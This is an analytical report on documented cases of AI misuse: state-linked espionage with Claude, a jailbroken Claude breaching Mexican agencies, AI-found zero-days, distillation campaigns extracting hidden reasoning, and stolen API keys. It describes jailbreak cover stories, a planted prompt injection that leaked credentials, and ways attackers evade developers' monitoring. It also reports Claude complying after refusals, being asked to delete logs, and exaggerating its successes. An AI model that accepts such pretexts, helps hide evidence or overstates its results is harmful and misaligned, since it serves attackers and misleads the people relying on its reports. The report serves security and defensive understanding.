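Many security researchers disliked the report. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Researchers objected mainly to what Anthropic had left out. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as the addresses of attacking computers, that let other organisations recognise the same attackers. Beaumont also thought existing tools could already do what Anthropic described, and that outsiders had little chance to check the account.

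The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without indicators, an organisation can't tell whether the same hackers attacked it too. American and allied security agencies had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign, so there was a precedent for releasing them.

Some critics called Anthropic's report "made up" and others thought the company had overstated the incident, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, describes researchers who didn't believe that a model could complete such long chains of work with so little help. They pointed to the small number of successful break-ins and compared AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit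 that has been useful for decades without making attackers much more dangerous.

Critics also objected to the attribution to China. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* describes a test in which someone gave Claude the report and asked whether it contained any evidence that the group was Chinese. Claude answered that it did not. Anthropic had not replied to the critics when the article appeared, but it stood by its report. A month later Graham repeated the 80–90% estimate to Congress.

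The complaint about indicators seems largely right. Anthropic notified the victims it knew of and shared information with authorities and industry partners, so some defenders got help. But it sees only what people do with Claude, and victims it failed to identify had no way to find out for themselves. Readers also have to take Anthropic's word for the attribution. It may have good evidence that it can't publish, as intelligence agencies often do, but readers can't check that evidence.

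The charge that Anthropic made up the campaign is much weaker. The company had something to gain, since it used the report to argue that defenders need AI. But it also admitted that spies had fooled its product and that the product had then given them invented results, which it had little reason to make up. The doubt about Claude's abilities has held up worst, because within weeks of the report another attacker was using Claude in much the same way, and this time the evidence came from someone other than Anthropic.

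### The breach of the Mexican government

Gambit's researchers found the second campaign while trying out new ways of observing hackers online, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), a Bloomberg story of 25 February. They came across public evidence of several recent attacks, and one set of files included long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records* calls the exposure "a significant oversight" by the attacker.

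Gambit published its findings the same day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a strong reason to want attention. It released a full technical report on 10 April, after delaying it to give the victims more time to respond, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

The attack began in late December 2025 at Mexico's federal tax authority. Gambit Security (2026) said the attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including tax records, civil registry files and voter data, and exposed about 195 million identities. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the 195 million taxpayer records must include many companies, dead people or duplicates, and "identities" is probably too strong a word for them. Gambit believes one person was responsible but has not named a suspect. Its researchers don't think a foreign government was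 involved.

The attacker told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty. GTG-1002 had used much the same excuse, and Anthropic had described it publicly a few weeks earlier. Claude was suspicious at first, especially when the attacker tried to hide from the Mexican government by asking the model to delete logs and command history. "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions", it replied, in a transcript that Gambit gave to Bloomberg.

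The attacker then stopped arguing and changed approach, and Claude complied. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of Gambit's technical report by another security company, reports that about 40 minutes passed between Claude's first refusal and the first commands on a live government server. Over 34 sessions, the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts and Claude ran 5,317 commands. Claude generated and ran around three quarters of the attacker's remote commands.

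Claude kept refusing some requests even after that. According to the science news site Live Science, Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, wrote that the model questioned whether operations were legitimate, asked for proof of authorisation and declined to make certain tools "throughout the campaign". Each refusal slowed the attacker down a little. The refusals could also have warned Anthropic, because an honest security tester should get fewer of them and be able to show some authorisation. It is not publicly known whether they set off any alarm.

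Like GTG-1002, the attacker doesn't seem to have needed any previously unknown flaws. Gambit found tailored exploits for 20 flaws, all already listed in the public catalogue that security staff use to plan repairs. The tax authority and other victims were running old or unpatched systems. Monterrey's water utility had maintained its systems better. The attacker took some procurement records there but repeatedly failed to get further into its network.

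### What the second model did

The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model to interpret data from the servers Claude had reached. According to SOCRadar, a program sent GPT-4.1 data from 305 of the tax authority's servers and got back 2,597 reports. The attacker used these reports to guide Claude's next steps.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had identified the attacker's attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. But its model can't have refused everything, because it produced 2,597 useful reports. OpenAI's statement could still be true if it referred only to requests that were openly about hacking, since a request to summarise technical data from a server can look like routine IT work. OpenAI may also have identified only some of the attacker's activity. Either way, neither developer could have seen the whole operation from its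 own records, because Anthropic's covered the break-ins and OpenAI's covered much of the analysis the attacker used to decide where to go next.

### Whether Anthropic already knew

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It also said that it feeds examples of malicious activity back into Claude and that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, contains probes that can disrupt misuse. A representative confirmed that the attacker had kept trying until a jailbreak worked.

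Neither Gambit Security, in its February announcement, nor Anthropic said whether Anthropic had noticed the attacker before Gambit got in touch. Anthropic most likely learned of the campaign from Gambit, because its statement begins with Gambit's claims and then turns to the bans, and because it would have had good reason to mention catching the attacker itself. OpenAI thanked Gambit for its "outreach" and said it had identified misuse, but didn't say which came first.

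Gambit later reported that the campaign ended in mid-February, about ten days before the story came out. If Anthropic's bans ended it, either Gambit had contacted the company by then or Anthropic acted on its own. If the attacker had already finished, the bans closed accounts no longer needed for the campaign. None of the three companies has published the date of the first contact or of the bans, so the detection lag is uncertain in this case too.

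Gambit said that other people already knew about the breach and that only the method was new. Mexican officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, though Claims Journal found it unclear whether these were the same ones. Mexico Business News' *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach* (2025) reported that on 30 December the tax authority denied a breach of its mobile invoicing app after somebody offered 120,000 digital receipts for sale. This may have been another sign of the attack, but nobody has shown that the receipts came from the attacker who used Claude. Even an official who was sure that data had been taken would have had no particular reason to contact an AI company.

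### One month, two months or more

Published accounts differ on how long the campaign lasted. Bloomberg reported roughly a month, Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* says two months, and Live Science says two and a half. The AI Incident Database's *Anthropic's Claude Was Reportedly Jailbroken To Allegedly Help Steal Sensitive Mexican Government Data* (2026) gives only an approximate start date.

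Most of the disagreement over the campaign's length probably comes from measuring different things. In February Gambit said that the attacker had hit ten government bodies and a financial institution within a month of the first break-in, and journalists may have taken that month for the length of the whole campaign. (The same announcement's summary and the April report both give nine government institutions.) Late December to mid-February is about seven weeks, which rounds up to two months. The longest figure makes sense only if it includes preparation. According to SOCRadar, the attacker set up the project and wrote prompts in November. Seven weeks is therefore the best estimate for the attacks themselves, but the misuse of Claude may have begun a month or more earlier.

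### Agencies that deny a breach

Several of the supposed victims say nothing happened to them. The table compares the losses Gambit reported, as summarised by SOCRadar, with each institution's response to Bloomberg. The tax authority's response comes from a later version of the story, The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal Mexican data trove*.

| Institution | What the attacker took, according to Gambit | Response |
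| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records | Found no evidence of a breach in its access logs |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records | Had identified no breach or unauthorised access in recent months |
| State of Jalisco | 50,000 patient records and 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | Denied a breach and said only federal networks were affected |
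| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records | No immediate comment |
| State of Michoacán | 2.28 million property records | No immediate comment |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 vendor bids | No immediate comment |

The denials don't fit together well. Jalisco's officials put the damage on federal networks, while the federal tax authority says it found none. The tax authority's denial also depends on its access logs, which are weak evidence because the attacker had asked Claude to delete logs and may have removed the relevant entries. Governments also have a motive to deny losing the records of domestic violence victims.

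Gambit's account may also be exaggerated, because much of its evidence consists of the attacker's conversations with Claude, and Anthropic found in the GTG-1002 case that Claude overstated its successes. Claude may have partly invented some of the break-ins in the Mexican logs. Invention can hardly explain everything, because Gambit also recovered more than 400 attack scripts and describes a working system that forged tax certificates from live government data. It better explains the less certain figures, such as the tens of millions of voter records that the attacker could supposedly have reached but didn't take.

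### Monitoring in one case, carelessness in the other

Anthropic caught GTG-1002 partly because the group was so active. The Mexican attacker was much quieter, with 1,088 prompts over seven weeks, or about 22 a day, which is fewer than many programmers send. The attack involved 5,317 commands, or about 109 a day. At three operations per second, GTG-1002 could have run that many in half an hour. Requests, operations and commands aren't quite the same thing, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. This difference in activity may explain why monitoring worked in September and apparently failed in the winter, although Anthropic had improved its classifiers for detecting hacking in between.

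With the fraudster's invented 1% daily chance of being shut down, an attacker has a 61% chance of lasting seven weeks. With a 5% daily chance, that falls to 8%. If Anthropic did learn of the Mexican campaign from Gambit, its real daily chance of catching such a quiet attacker was probably closer to 1% than to 5%. One case can't settle this, particularly since an attacker whom Anthropic had banned on the third day would never have made the news.

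If the attacker had put a password on the files, Gambit would have had no conversations to read. The agencies might still have discovered the thefts, but investigators usually can't tell from the commands a hacked server received whether a person or a model wrote them. The forged tax certificates might eventually have led the police to the attacker, and a seized computer might have contained the logs, but that could have taken years.

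Anthropic would still have had its own copy of the conversations for as long as it kept them. The conversations included repeated refusals and a request to destroy evidence, so a search for that combination could have found them. Without such a search, the attacker would have kept the accounts and a working way past Claude's refusals, and could have used both against another target.

Attackers can easily lock their files, but they have a reason to keep them within reach. Claude wrote detailed notes for GTG-1002 at every stage, which let operators resume an interrupted attack or hand it to colleagues. Such notes are just as useful to anyone else who gets hold of them. A hacker who uses a developer's model therefore has to worry about the developer's records as well as his own, which are the only ones he can protect.

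Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated 2026 intrusions in Latin America, including attacks on Mexican ministries and a transport organisation. It linked the Mexican attacks to the activity Gambit had described but did not establish that the same person was behind both. These attackers, too, had left their prompt history and scripts open to the internet, on a server still in use in June. If they were the same people, the bans Anthropic and OpenAI had confirmed by 25 February didn't stop them from breaking into another network in April.

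Unit 42 concludes that such carelessness remains the most reliable way to track less skilled attackers who use AI. In this case, though, its researchers first saw the attackers inside a victim's network, then traced the address that received the stolen data to the exposed server. If the attackers had locked that server, Unit 42 would still have known about the break-in but would have learned much less about how the attackers used AI.

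## Private searches for software flaws and extraction techniques

GTG-1002 and the Mexican attacker needed only known software flaws and a cover story that Claude would accept. Other groups have searched for new discoveries much more systematically. They try thousands of possibilities, keep whatever works and tell nobody. Some use a model to look for flaws in other companies' software, while others look for ways to extract information that the model's developer keeps hidden.

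### A private collection of flaws

Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, Hunan. Two were computing undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic doesn't say whether a government directed them.

The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions and companies in energy, finance and healthcare. It copied hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic also says the break-ins the operators carried out by hand were all inside China. If so, the automated part of the operation presumably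 retrieved the Southeast Asian records.

Alongside these attacks, the group ran a research programme to find new flaws. Claude examined a product, suggested where it might be weak, wrote code to exploit the weakness and tested it on a copy of the product in the group's own lab. When an exploit worked, the group added it to a private collection. The programme kept running while the operators were away and saved notes so that each session could build on the last.

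The group focused most of its effort on a major security product and confirmed several previously unknown flaws in it. A spy would value these more than most flaws, because the product runs on networks worth spying on and is meant to detect intruders. The group also developed working exploits for several families of network and security appliances. One workflow that ran continuously on network appliances produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

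The private collection that Ablon and Bogart studied held a little over 200 exploits from 14 years, or about 15 a year. Those were working exploits, whereas GTG-10007's dozen were only possible flaws. Claude had exaggerated its findings to GTG-1002, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the dozen GTG-10007 confirmed. If only a quarter were real, the workflow would still find about 36 a year, more than twice the older collection's rate.

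### Secrets from two companies

GTG-10007 hid the flaws it found from the products' makers, who therefore couldn't fix them. It also hid from Anthropic that Claude was finding the flaws, so until Anthropic detected the group, the company couldn't stop the search or learn from it.

A product's maker might find one of the flaws itself and patch it, but it could not tell that a model had found the same flaw for somebody else. Claude had suggested the flaws and written the exploits, so the details had passed through Anthropic's machines. As long as Anthropic kept records of them, it could have worked out what the group had found and warned each maker.

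It is not publicly known whether it did. Anthropic says it banned the accounts, added monitoring and, as in its other cases, shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. It doesn't name the products or mention telling their makers, perhaps because the flaws were still unfixed when it published. It also doesn't say when the group first used Claude, so outsiders can't calculate how long the search ran.

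The group lost access to those accounts when they were banned, but it kept its collection. If outsiders rediscover secret flaws at the 5.7% a year that Ablon and Bogart estimated, a group holding a dozen flaws has about an even chance that nobody else will find any of them within a year. That chance is probably lower now, because defenders also use AI to search for flaws.

The group made itself easier to investigate by using Claude for attacks as well as research. Anthropic saw the group try to break into several governments' appliances, which were of the same kinds the group had been studying. A more careful group could have used Claude only to find the flaws and attacked without it. Anthropic would then have seen activity that resembled legitimate security research.

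### The zero-day that Google found

On 11 May 2026, Google's threat researchers reported the first zero-day exploit that they believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google learned of the hidden flaw from the exploit rather than from a record of someone using a model. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), well-known criminal hackers were planning together to attack many organisations at once. Google's analysts examined exploits connected with the plan, though Google doesn't explain how the analysts got them.

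One exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the check a login system makes after the password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. An attacker would still have needed a valid username and password. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the two worked together to disrupt the attack. In a short announcement, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google said only that its discovery "may have prevented" a wide-scale attack. It named neither the tool nor the criminals.

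Google had several reasons to think that a model had written the script. The code was laid out like a textbook example and full of explanations suited to a student, which criminals have little reason to write for each other. It also included an invented severity score. Security staff use these scores to decide which flaws to fix first, but an unreported flaw has no official score.

Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that a model helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit. The evidence that it helped with the exploit is stronger. If a person had found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script, the script would contain the same explanations and might well contain the same false score.

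Google infers that AI discovered the flaw from the type of flaw it was. The tool's programmer had built in an exception that contradicted the tool's own login rules. Conventional scanners tend to miss such mistakes because they mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. Models are better at spotting them because they can work out what the programmer meant the code to do. But a person who reads code carefully can do that too, so it is plausible but not certain that AI found this flaw.

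### Learning from an exploit without the model's records

Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini, its own model, and it hasn't identified another. The tool's maker could fix the flaw from the exploit alone, without knowing which model was used. But unless the model is identified, its developer can't ban the account, read the prompts, or find out whether the model refused at first, what changed its answer, or how many other flaws the user found. If the criminals ran a model with published weights, no developer ever had a record of any of this.

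A developer could still learn from the case by giving its own model the unpatched version of the tool. It could check whether the model finds the flaw, and whether the model will write an exploit for a user who shows no sign of authorisation. This would test the model's ability and safeguards on a flaw that criminals had wanted. The developer could also search its stored conversations for discussion of the tool.

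To do either, the developer would need to know which tool it was, and Google hasn't publicly named it. A search that found nothing would also prove little, because the criminals may have used another company's model or the conversations may be gone.

Google did see the research of another group, the North Korean hackers APT45, as it happened. The group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google took the repetition as a sign of automation. An investigator would learn most from having both the prompts, which Google had in this case, and the finished exploit, which it had in the two-factor case.

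### Twelve thousand attempts to extract Claude's reasoning

The next searches targeted the AI models themselves. A laboratory that distils a rival's model learns more if it gets the reasoning the model produces before answering, as well as the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI hide much of this reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on it, so a way to extract it is valuable to a competitor for as long as it works.

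Unlike breaking into a government network, distillation is a standard technique that developers often use on their own models. Anthropic objects to distillation that is covert, large-scale and done without permission. It also argues that the copies are dangerous because Claude's safeguards don't carry over to them. In the company's own research, a distilled model could help people gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied conversations contained little about either subject. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, though the argument may still be correct.

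In one case that Anthropic describes, an unnamed laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. The vast majority failed. The laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

The laboratory did what a developer's own testers do before a release, but kept the results to itself. Anthropic doesn't say how many techniques worked. If one in a thousand did, the laboratory had 12, and Anthropic would have had to block all of them to stop a campaign that needed only one.

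But the test also gave Anthropic a list of everything the laboratory had tried, including which techniques had worked. If analysts had recognised the test at the time, they could have blocked those techniques before the larger campaign began. Anthropic doesn't say whether its analysts noticed the test then or found it later while tracing the campaign.

### The size of the campaigns

Between February and September 2026, Anthropic disrupted campaigns that it attributed with high confidence to seven Chinese laboratories. It published the number of exchanges for five of them, where an exchange is one request and the model's reply.

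| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

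The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that both were active for all 92 days. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, 12,000 requests would take about six minutes.

These figures are far higher than those developers reported early in the year. In February, The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* described a campaign of just over 100,000 requests to Gemini as massive. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third laboratory, MiniMax, of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. DeepSeek's share was only about 150,000 exchanges, but its total for two weeks in July was 80 times that. Some of the growth may reflect better detection.

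Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba raise the same possibility. In a letter to US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic reported about 28.8 million exchanges through roughly 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) gives nearly the same figures. Anthropic's September total of 151 million covers May to July, so at least 122 million of those exchanges weren't in the June count.

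If these exchanges all came after 5 June, Alibaba averaged about 2.2 million a day for the next eight weeks, which is possible because it is below the peak. Most of the campaign would then have taken place after Anthropic had detected it, blamed Alibaba and written to the Senate. Otherwise, Anthropic missed a large part of the traffic in its first count. Either way, the campaign continued after Anthropic detected it in June.

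### Accounts that came back after a ban

Alibaba could continue partly because it had spare accounts. Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in these pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests the laboratories were buying access from the same resellers. Just Security, an American law and policy site, reports that in the earlier campaigns new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones.

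A ban therefore removes some of a laboratory's accounts but doesn't stop a technique from working. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts, so that it can ban them together. This should make each ban more disruptive for the laboratory, but it also lets the campaign run longer during the investigation.

Better safeguards on one model can also push a search to other models. Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable, but Fable's safeguards made the results so poor that Zhipu gave up on it. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. That other company may not have known to expect the attempt.

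### Replies to the accusations

The laboratories have said little in public. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, covered the June letter. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, who once ran a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He compared the accusations to kicking away a ladder so that nobody else can climb it. Anthropic also accused SenseTime in September.

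China's government has been more forthcoming. When the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September, the Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless. A spokesperson said that distillation was common and neutral, and that American companies practised it too, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry responded on 9 September, a day before Anthropic published its figure of 151 million, so it wasn't responding to that figure.

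In July, independent researchers objected that American officials had offered no evidence that Moonshot had distilled US models to make Kimi K3, and some pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Anthropic is well placed to count requests to Claude, and it has described some of its evidence about who sent them. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that Anthropic used technical details attached to requests in the February campaigns to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own systems. Outsiders can't check these attributions. It is even harder to tell how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models, because only the laboratories can see the training runs.

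### OpenAI's 15,000 accounts

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a similar campaign against its own models. The operators had found a new way to make the models reproduce their hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that they did this without breaking the company's encryption or getting into its databases.

The earliest activity OpenAI knows of was on 1 July, at a low level. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign. The misuse therefore ran for at least 27 days. It is less clear how long OpenAI took to detect it, because the company may have noticed the activity on 1 July or found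 it later by searching its records.

OpenAI isn't sure that all 15,000 accounts belonged to one operation. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot but published no evidence, and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Other news outlets, including Semafor, reported the accusation the same day (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Moonshot did not respond to it, according to *ChatGPT under attack?* (The News International, 2026).

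Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, only weeks behind the people exploiting it. If they had reported it in June, OpenAI might have fixed it before the campaign began. OpenAI says that other companies' models have the same weakness, and Anthropic found both Moonshot and DeepSeek using a closely related method on Claude. Each may have found it independently, or one may have copied it from another. OpenAI fixed the bug and shared information about the campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group where AI companies exchange safety information.

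### Why using a discovery makes it easier to detect

Searching for a technique requires testing many candidates, and distilling a model requires using the technique on a large scale, so both leave more traces than a single conversation. If a classifier had a one-in-10,000 chance of flagging each forbidden request, the Mexican attacker's 1,088 prompts would have had about a 10% chance of setting it off at least once, and a test of 12,000 requests would have had a 70% chance. A day at Alibaba's peak would have set it off about 300 times.

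A distiller can spread requests over many accounts so that each account looks harmless. At Alibaba's peak, accounts averaged about 860 exchanges per day, which is a lot for one person. The 4,000 users in OpenAI's case averaged only four prompts each over two days. The same hypothetical classifier would have flagged one or two of their 16,000 prompts, and a developer that banned only the flagged accounts would have left the campaign almost intact.

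An investigator has to connect the accounts to find the rest. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of activity, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. This coordination helped DeepSeek send requests faster and more reliably, but it also showed that the accounts belonged together. A laboratory could coordinate its accounts less closely, but would probably collect data more slowly.

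This trade-off is much less severe for someone who has found a software flaw. A distiller has to keep sending requests to the developer whose model he is copying, whereas a hacker needs the model only until the exploit works, and can then use the exploit against other people's systems without the model's developer seeing anything. The developer's best chance of catching the hacker is therefore during the search for the flaw. Afterwards, detection depends mostly on victims and security companies, who are more likely to notice an attack on thousands of organisations than a break-in at one.

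Some laboratories have also found ways to collect Claude's answers without writing the requests themselves. Over ten days, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers the answers as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic detected this even though the requests came from real users and were spread over 5,380 accounts, averaging fewer than six per account per day.

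SenseTime bought records of conversations that ordinary people had with Claude through intermediaries. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to record its customers' conversations with American models. Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations either laboratory obtained. Saved conversations can be resold or shared any number of times without another request to Claude.

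## Attackers who used stolen keys and other people's accounts

The laboratories that distilled Claude relied on thousands of fraudulent accounts. Other attackers have used real customers' accounts, usually by stealing an API key. A program sends this key with every request, and the company running the model bills the customer for any request that includes it, even if someone else sent it. The key is too long to guess. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, it is a string of 52 random characters, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025).

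### Money, computing and cover

Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen key, run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's identity. The last of these matters most for concealment, because the developer's records then link the activity to the owner instead of the thief.

Many owners expose their keys by accident when they publish software that contains them. Thieves run programs that search public code and mobile apps for these keys. They also take keys from companies they have broken into.

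A stolen key's misuse is harder to notice when the owner uses the key heavily. Suppose a thief sends 200 requests a day. If the owner sends 10,000, the total rises by 2%, which looks like ordinary variation, but if the owner sends only 100, the total triples. A thief who spreads the 200 requests evenly over 20 keys adds only ten to each, so even an owner who sends 100 sees a rise of just 10%.

### Microsoft and Storm-2139

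The best-documented early case is Microsoft's pursuit of a group it calls Storm-2139. The group used DALL·E, an OpenAI image model that Microsoft runs for its own customers, so Microsoft had the records.

In late July 2024, Microsoft's incident team found that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The problem looked isolated, and the team revoked the key. More stolen keys then appeared on an anonymous message board, Microsoft recounted in 2025. Microsoft replaced 379 keys and notified their owners.

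Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group into creators who wrote the software, providers who adapted it and sold access, and users who made the images. A user's request went to a relay, which attached a stolen key and passed the request on to Microsoft. Someone claimed in an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers that one such relay had more than 3,500 users. At least three of the users Microsoft sued don't seem to have made anything forbidden, so they may only have wanted cheap access.

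Microsoft sued ten unidentified people on 19 December 2024, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Members began blaming one another, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to inform on the rest. On 27 February 2025, seven months after the discovery, Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

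Microsoft (2025) referred the case in March to the US Justice Department, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol. The outcome is unclear. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list that runs to June 2026, mentions arrests or prison sentences in some other cases, but no arrests, prison sentences or court judgment in this one.

Microsoft did learn what the users had discovered. Its analysts read the prompts, worked out how the users were getting past the image filters, and changed the safeguards. A sexualised picture of a celebrity breaks the rules whoever asks for it, so the analysts had an advantage that investigators of hacking often lack. Microsoft had found one misused key in its own records, and learned that there were many only from a public post on the message board.

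### A month of hacking on other people's keys

In the spring of 2026 a lone French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist used only stolen keys throughout the month-long campaign. A program the hacktivist had written looked for exposed keys in public software packages, checked which ones worked and alternated between them, so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

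The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets. The stolen data totalled between 12 and 26 gigabytes and included lists of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. A platform for managing political campaigns lost about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions.

With Claude's help, the hacktivist then built a search engine to expose people linked to the targeted political movement. It combined the stolen files with tens of millions of rows from other breaches, including national health identifiers, and visitors to a hidden website could search it by name. Building such a tool used to take a team, and the harm to the people listed continues after the keys stop working.

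The campaign also uncovered a dangerous, previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, that could give an outsider an administrator's account. Claude helped to write and debug an exploit for it, which worked against at least four sites. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. That may be a fair description of the whole campaign, which also used many familiar methods, but WordPress's developers would surely have wanted to hear about the flaw. Anthropic doesn't say whether it told them.

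The attackers used stolen keys throughout the campaign, so their work on that exploit must have reached Anthropic under the name of an uninvolved customer.

### Keys stolen during break-ins

The hacktivist collected keys that their owners had left in public. GTG-50014, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who also sold card records and claimed bug bounties, took AI keys while stealing other things from companies. One affiliate looked for ways into companies by downloading 1.8 million Android apps and searching them for passwords and keys of every kind.

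For roughly three weeks, the group used one victim's AI key and account to break into a French retail chain, probe an online identity platform, continue attacking a nonprofit, and work on its own shop for stolen card records. The victim may not have known the key was stolen, because the attackers had taken it from a supplier of business software rather than from the victim.

Attackers like these can do a lot in three weeks. In another break-in, they used a single stolen login token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third, attackers copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

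GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, deliberately targeted AI companies. He had earlier attacked hotel-booking and financial platforms, taking about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and seeking between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. He then attacked an AI vendor that ran an automated testing system. He planted instructions where the system would read them, which caused it to expose its credentials, including keys for several developers' models. His software automatically switched to those keys and continued attacking the vendor at the vendor's expense.

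He repeated the method against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic doesn't say how many of them he got keys from. He said he wanted to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, and all of them failed.

The attempt matters because developers rely on small groups of early testers, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra. Somebody who steals a tester's key may get the same early access with no intention of reporting anything. According to Anthropic, other groups are also trying to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. A developer therefore has to choose testers who can protect their keys and whom it trusts.

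In all of these cases, Anthropic says the thieves took keys from its customers and never got into its own systems. Outsiders can't check this, but the methods Anthropic describes wouldn't have required breaking into its systems.

### Who could notice first

Only the owner knows which requests its programs were supposed to send. It can see its bill and total use, and Microsoft advises customers to set up alerts for unusual activity. Without an alert, an owner who relies on a monthly bill might not see three weeks of misuse until it has ended. Even then, somebody has to recognise the extra cost as theft rather than, say, a new product using more than expected.

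A developer that stores requests may recognise an attack from their content, even without realising that the key is stolen. But hacking requests can be ambiguous. If the key belongs to a security firm, requests to probe a network may look like the firm's normal work. The firm could say at once whether the requests were its own, but the developer would have to be suspicious enough to ask.

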